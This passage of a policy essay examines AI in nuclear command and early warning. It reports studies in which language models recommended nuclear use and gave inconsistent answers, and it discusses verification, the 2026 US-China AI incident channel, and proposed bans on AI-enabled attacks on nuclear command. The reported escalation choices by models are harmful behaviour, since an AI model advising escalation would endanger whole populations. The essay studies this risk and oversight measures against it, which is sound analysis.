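The gap between this and Payne's results is smaller than it looks, because his games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 27 per cent of games of that length. Much of the difference remains unexplained. Playing to win against an opponent who escalates probably accounts for some of it, along with the different models and options.

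The models often changed their answers between runs, which is the most useful finding for anyone thinking of using one as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and no sign that another run might give a different one. Asking five times would reveal the inconsistency, but agreement between runs does not prove that the advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

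Wording also had an effect. Adding two sentences, one calling the situation a threat to the state's survival and the other mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, though the change was not significant for five of the eight models. The country being advised mattered more, with the models choosing a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different doctrines.

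Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human answers to compare with, that all the prompts were in English, and that a military system with its own instructions and documents might behave differently. The five options also left out private signals, consulting allies and asking for more information. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed, on escalation and the other subjects, combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The fixed list had hidden those answers, and a fixed list given to a president could do the same.

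Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date. Testers will probably still need to repeat the question, vary the wording and add a deadline before trusting a model's apparent caution.

### When AI would improve the decision

Long argues for AI in early warning by comparing it with the present system, which is already highly automated. AI could compare a new signal with records of past launches and quickly add intelligence about the enemy's readiness. Long accepts that AI could raise a false alarm, but thinks this risk is "likely modest" next to that of the existing system. He gives no figures, and the public record contains none that would settle the question. Still, his comparison is the right one, because the alternative to AI is tired officers and older computers, which also make mistakes.

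AI could have advantages over human officers and older warning systems. Its attention does not lapse on a night shift, and it can check every reading against every other. It could give a probability where an older system gives only an alarm, so a president would hear "about a 9 per cent chance of an attack" instead of "attack detected". It could also search for innocent explanations, such as a scheduled satellite launch, while officers deal with the threatening one.

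But fewer false alarms could still mean more danger if leaders come to trust the warnings too much. Suppose that today a false alarm occurs once in 10,000 periods and leaders would launch in response to one in 1,000 of them, which makes one mistaken launch in 10 million periods. AI then cuts false alarms tenfold, but leaders trust the new system so much that they would launch in response to one in 50. Mistaken launches would now come once in 5 million periods, twice as often. AI reduces this danger only if leaders' trust rises more slowly than the system's reliability, and testing the software alone cannot show how much they will trust it.

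Independence is the condition with the most historical support. In 1979 and 1980 officers could look at sensor readings that had not passed through the faulty computer. An AI system would need a similar arrangement, in which some officers get the radar and satellite data by another route and reach a view before they read the AI's assessment. Saltini and Pan suggest using event trees, which trace each way an error might get past every safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software reports a threat that does not exist once in ten years, a separate system catches 99 in 100 such errors, and officers catch 99 in 100 of the rest. A false threat would reach the leader about once in 100,000 years. If the same number of officers checked only the AI's own summary and caught half the remaining errors, it would happen about once in 2,000 years. Saltini and Pan note that the method is weakest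 at estimating human and organisational failures, and the result here depends on such an estimate, the share of errors the officers catch.

An AI warning system is hard to test. To be about 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 periods, testers would need some 30,000 periods without one. If a period is a day, that is 82 years. Testers can replay old recordings and simulate unusual conditions, but simulations include only conditions that someone has thought of. They also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack with which to measure how often the system would miss one. At a minimum, they could feed the system the kinds of fault that have already happened, such as exercise data in a live channel, random digits and sunlight on clouds. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting wanted evaluators to test the people and the software together,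 because a team can perform badly even when its software is good.

Officers also need practice at disagreeing with the AI system, because those who see only correct warnings in training will learn to agree with it. Their training needs to include exercises in which the system is wrong but reports high confidence, others in which it is right but the officers doubt it, and some in which it is switched off.

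Even then, AI can save only some of the minutes. In Blair's schedule, the president's briefing begins after about nine minutes, before the ground radars pick up the missiles. Faster software could bring the briefing forward, but the radars still couldn't detect a warhead until it rose above their horizon. A president briefed at minute six would have three extra minutes but, at first, only the satellites' evidence, and would probably do best to use the extra time to wait for the radars.

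## Whether the promise can be made specific and checked

A government could follow all of this advice, giving officers separate data and having them practise disagreeing with the machine, and still be unable to prove it to a rival. To confirm that no machine can order a launch, a foreign inspector would have to find every computer connected to the nuclear forces, read its software and understand what it does. The inspector would also need some assurance that nobody would change the software afterwards.

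Verification is harder with software than with missiles. A silo takes months to build, and satellites can observe the work, whereas an engineer can copy a one-terabyte program to another drive in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. The forbidden feature may also be a single setting. The American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would stay in manual mode until a crisis, so an inspector who visited in peacetime could truthfully report that a human was in the loop.

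Cryptography helps a little. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector could use one to confirm that this year's program is the one she examined last year, but she could not use it to learn anything about a second computer in another room.

Random inspections work for missile limits but not for this promise. Suppose a country has 500 missile sites and hides an illegal missile at each of 50 of them. Inspectors who visit 25 sites at random have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. Now suppose that one of the roughly 250 systems in American nuclear command contains a hidden launch program. Inspectors who examine 25 systems at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, even if they would recognise it at once. Missing it would also matter more, because a single launch program would break the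 promise, while a few extra missiles hardly matter between large nuclear powers.

### When an inspection reveals too much

Few governments would let the inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arming is expensive for both, because monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to prove compliance without revealing so much that the rival could use the knowledge against it. An agreement is possible only if the least openness that would expose cheating (V) is no greater than the most that a country can safely allow (S).

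Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had good reason to fear the UN inspections, since American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Negotiators can sometimes find a level of openness that satisfies both sides. The 1991 START treaty, for example, limited mobile launchers and required crews, on request, to open the garage roofs at a base and display their launchers to the other side's satellites. The Americans could count the Soviet launchers without learning where they would go in a crisis.

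Nuclear command offers few opportunities like this. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out an automatic launch would also learn which links to jam, where the reserve command posts are and how long a decision takes. A country with few survivable weapons can tolerate less exposure than one with many, so China would probably refuse more inspection than the United States would.

Some parts of the launch process are also easier to check than others. Officers could show foreign visitors that a missile will not fire until two people turn keys, and reveal very little by doing so. The visitors might miss a bypass, but they would have some evidence about how the country carries out an order. To check that people still control early warning, they would have to examine the sensors, the software and the officers' instructions, which are among a nuclear state's most valuable secrets.

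Coe and Vaynman's argument applies less to the narrow Lima promise. They explain limits on weapons that each side would like to have, which gives each side a reason to cheat. A government with secure forces gains almost nothing by secretly letting a machine order a launch, so its rival can accept very weak monitoring (in Coe and Vaynman's terms, V is close to zero).

Better surveillance and targeting could make verification less acceptable to governments even as the need for it grows. A government that fears for its weapons has more reason to automate command and control, so its rival needs more openness to be sure that it hasn't. But that government can also safely reveal less, because any detail might help an attacker.

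### What could hold an unchecked promise together

Self-interest is the main source of restraint at present, but it depends on leaders feeling secure. Domestic law is a useful additional check because a legislature can see what foreign inspectors cannot. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, the US Congress ordered an independent "failsafe" review of the safety of American nuclear weapons and their command system. Section 1638, the later provision on "positive human actions", gives an officer something to cite if a superior wants to remove people from the process. Neither would do much to reassure Beijing, which cannot read the review's secret findings. China has no comparable outside check, since its armed forces answer to a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

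Breaking the promise harms a government's reputation only if somebody finds out. An automatic launch system deters only enemies who know about it, so a government that built one as a deterrent would have to reveal the breach. But a government that automated because it feared a coup, or wanted to be sure of revenge, could keep the system secret.

China and the United States also each have reason to fear that a false alarm on the other side could destroy their cities, which gives both an interest in keeping the rule and in persuading the other to keep it. This makes the promise less fragile than a limit on missiles. If one side builds extra missiles, the other may need more to keep up, but if one side automates its launch decision, automating in reply adds a second machine that could start a war by accident. Copying the breach would therefore be a poor punishment, though a government that had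 just discovered the breach might not be calm enough to see this.

### What made Cold War measures last

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow often settled for confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make intentions easier to read without limiting weapons. One of the most durable was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear, signal their movements and stop aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in simulated attacks. The two navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

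It needed no inspectors, because a captain knows when another ship is aiming at him and can photograph it. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and naval officers handled the complaints privately, which kept most complaints out of wider disputes.

A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union comes closer to the present problem. Each government promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or if it saw signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that detected the problem had to judge whether the risk was great enough to require notification. The agreement stayed in force but did not give Moscow much confidence. After the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors.

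In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a more ambitious successor, a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data. Disputes over taxes and liability delayed it, relations worsened, and it never opened.

An AI incident is more like a false alarm than a near-collision at sea, because the other government may see nothing, or may see only the effects and misread them. A channel for discussing such incidents therefore depends on each side's willingness to report embarrassing failures in its own systems.

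### The September agreement and what followed

The United States and China agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026. In New York, American officials proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. Lonergan quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

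Donald Trump seemed less interested. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, he did not expect the summit to produce guardrails. He wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and believed that China did too. By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed on two things:

- **A dialogue.** In what Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.
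- **An incident channel.** They would set up a bilateral line of communication for incidents involving the technology.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and they are almost identical apart from the name. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". Both texts say "next" because one exchange had already taken place. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held it during the trade talks before the summit.

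The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work could matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel if it puts the right officers in touch.

The United States and China have published very little about how their AI channel will work. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would report. Two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, added only that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A commercial chatbot that leaked customers' data might qualify, while a fault in a missile-warning program might be too secret to report.

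Bessent gave the fullest description of the November agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. It was still due on 17 November, and two days later Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Their governments may count that conversation as the exchange. Neither Bessent, describing the trip to CNBC, nor Xinhua, in its account of the presidents' meeting, mentioned a separate session. There is no public agenda or list of participants, and no sign that anyone discussed missile warning.

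Trump also limited what the talks could produce. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control. In an interview on the same trip, Trump said that he and Xi favoured some minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those guardrails would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

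Trump can reject worldwide rules for AI companies and still accept a bilateral rule for armed forces. Bessent made roughly this distinction when he told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In practice, military AI and competition overlap. In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories should keep their lead. An administration that thinks this way will probably not share its best testing methods and is even less likely to accept foreign inspectors.

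The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as business for that meeting, but not AI. The presidents could still raise AI, or announce how the channel will work.

Part of the difficulty may be that trade officials from the Treasury and China's commerce ministry run the dialogue, and neither agency operates missile-warning systems. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because the people in the talks commanded ships. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while Washington divides the subject among several offices, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

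### Rules for attacks on nuclear command

The most specific recent proposals come from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who wrote separate contributions to Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both had taken part in a US-Chinese expert dialogue on AI and national security that has met since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

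Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack would have trouble telling any of these from a deliberate attack.

Her rule is easy to state and addresses a danger that the Lima promise leaves out, but it restricts who may start an attack without banning the attack itself. Under the rule, an American president could still order an AI system to disable Chinese launch communications. China would have less reason to fear an accident, but its fear of a disarming strike would be as justified as before. Chinese technicians might detect the intrusion, but they could not tell from the code whether a person had approved it.

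Jiang would go further on launch decisions, with explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. The word "autonomously" leaves the same gap as Sisson's rule, since a human could still order AI to attack those systems. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

A complete ban on interference with NC3 would close that gap. It has a partial precedent in the 1972 arms agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. But a ban on cyber intrusions would be harder to keep, because intelligence agencies want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch. The code an agency plants to spy on a system may also look exactly like code that could later shut it down.

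A ban on disruption alone would still allow spying. The victim would at least notice a breach when the system failed, though by then it might be too late to respond. The ban would be most useful in a limited conventional war, when both sides still wanted to avoid a nuclear one and needed a clear limit.

### A hotline for AI accidents

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber defences could escalate faster than people can follow. One country's software might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A caller could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

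A hotline helps only if somebody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She blames a hierarchy in which nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take "days if not longer", while a president deciding whether to launch has only minutes.

The person answering also has to believe the caller, and a deliberate attacker would claim that it was an accident too. Suppose the victim thinks there is an even chance of an accident. If every caller gives the same excuse, the call doesn't change that estimate. A promise that the victim can check is better evidence. Suppose the caller promises to stop the program within five minutes, which 80 per cent of governments with a real accident could do, but only 10 per cent of deliberate attackers would (these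 percentages are invented). If the program stops on time, the chance that it was an accident rises to about 89 per cent. Governments could agree on a few such promises in advance, which would be a useful first task for the new channel.

Lonergan sensibly judges the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, which might reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making each side more transparent to the other. By that standard, the lack of inspectors is not a decisive objection. She also accepts that the measures would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power. They would not, for example, make a Chinese mobile launcher any harder to find.

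### Shared definitions and shared tests

Jiang wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation. Su and colleagues at SIPRI want governments to work out what oversight means for each nuclear-related function. This approach is more promising than one general definition, because a warning officer and a launch crew control different things. For warning, a rule might require two officers to examine sensor data that had not passed through the AI. For planning, it might require a person to add options to any list that software produced.

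Governments could publish such rules without publishing code. A rival could not confirm that officers followed them, but it could ask about a specific procedure. The rules would also give a country's own auditors something to test. A shared definition would therefore be worth having even if nobody verified it. But it would not address targeting, and a frightened government might later relax its rules to save time.

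Exchanges on testing face a similar limit. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins help here, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. Negotiators can refer to those more easily than to secret military programmes. An agreement might, for example, name a published method for checking how often a model changes its answer when testers reword the question.

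Both countries could use such a test at home and report only that they had done so, which would reveal very little. But a model that passes may still fail when used in a particular warning system by officers who trust it too much. The two countries would also have to overcome some political suspicion. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and the United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

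The Perry World House project is looking for measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. It identifies the usual obstacles of finding a shared interest, trusting the other side to keep its word and getting an agreement through domestic politics. It adds that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new. This last obstacle probably applies more to surveillance than to launch authority, since armed forces are still discovering how AI can help them search.

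SIPRI's report includes another option that could eventually extend to the counterforce problem. Nuclear-armed states would identify the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising, including for deterrence. China might name software that predicts where mobile launchers will go, and the United States might name a program that launches on warning. Listing these concerns would not restrict any system, but it would show each side which tools worried the other most. Su and colleagues suggest bilateral talks or wider forums, including the REAIM summits, though China refused to endorse the 2024 REAIM blueprint.

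Nobel laureates who met at the University of Chicago in July 2025 urged nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control and oversight of nuclear command and control as AI advances. Their appeal is broader than the Lima promise because it covers the command system as well as the final decision. The laureates cannot check whether states comply, but they can make abandoning human control look irresponsible, so a government caught doing it would suffer more damage to its reputation.

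The table compares these ideas with limits on the tools that threaten retaliatory forces.

| Measure | Could a rival detect a breach? | Would it reduce fear of a disarming strike? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably not before a launch | No |
| Only humans may start AI cyberattacks on NC3 | It might detect the attack, but not who or what started it | Slightly, by reducing the risk of accidents |
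| No disruption of NC3 at all | Often, once a system failed | Yes, but only for the command system |
| Shared definition of human control | Only if officials revealed their practices | No |
| AI incident channel or hotline | It would know if nobody answered, but not if nobody reported | No |
| Exchanges on testing | Partly, where the standards are public | No |
| Limits on tracking retaliatory forces | Sometimes; it could count satellites, but not see how software uses the data | Yes |

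### Why the tools outside nuclear command are harder to limit

Restraint on counterforce tools limits what a country can do to another country's weapons, while restraint inside NC3 limits how it uses its own. The United States lost no military advantage by what it agreed to at Lima. If it agreed not to track Chinese mobile launchers, it would give up a capability it has spent decades trying to build, and China would gain more than it gave up.

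Washington may not want such a bargain. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said in August 2026 that he wanted limited nuclear options "that advantage us", in remarks quoted by Perry World House. He was talking about managing escalation in a conventional war, not planning a disarming strike. Chinese planners might still wonder why a country seeking an advantage would protect their ability to retaliate.

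The tools also have too many other uses. A radar satellite that can follow a missile launcher can also follow a tank, and the United States would want that ability in a war over Taiwan. The same satellites may be needed to check an arms agreement. Those 1972 promises protected each side's ability to look at the other's weapons. A treaty that blinded the satellites to protect launchers would also make the launchers harder to count.

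Negotiators could limit hardware instead. Countries can count large satellites in orbit, so a cap on radar satellites would be fairly easy to verify. It might preserve the gaps in coverage that launchers need to get away. But AI can get more out of each satellite by predicting where a launcher will reappear, and an inspector counting satellites would miss this. The cap would also have to cover commercial and allied satellites, or it would have little effect.

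During the Cold War, arms control writers proposed zones where missile submarines could patrol without enemy submarines hunting them. Such a zone near the Chinese coast would make China's noisy submarines safer, but the American navy would have to stay out of waters where it might need to fight Chinese warships. Breaches would also often go unnoticed, because submarines trail each other quietly.

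Countries might find it easier to agree on rules about behaviour than on limits on equipment. Each could promise not to attack the other's early-warning satellites or nuclear command links during a conventional war. The victim would usually notice a breach, as a captain did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so links that serve its nuclear role may also help it strike American bases and ships. To keep the promise, American commanders would have to refrain from attacking those links even while the missiles were being fired at their forces.
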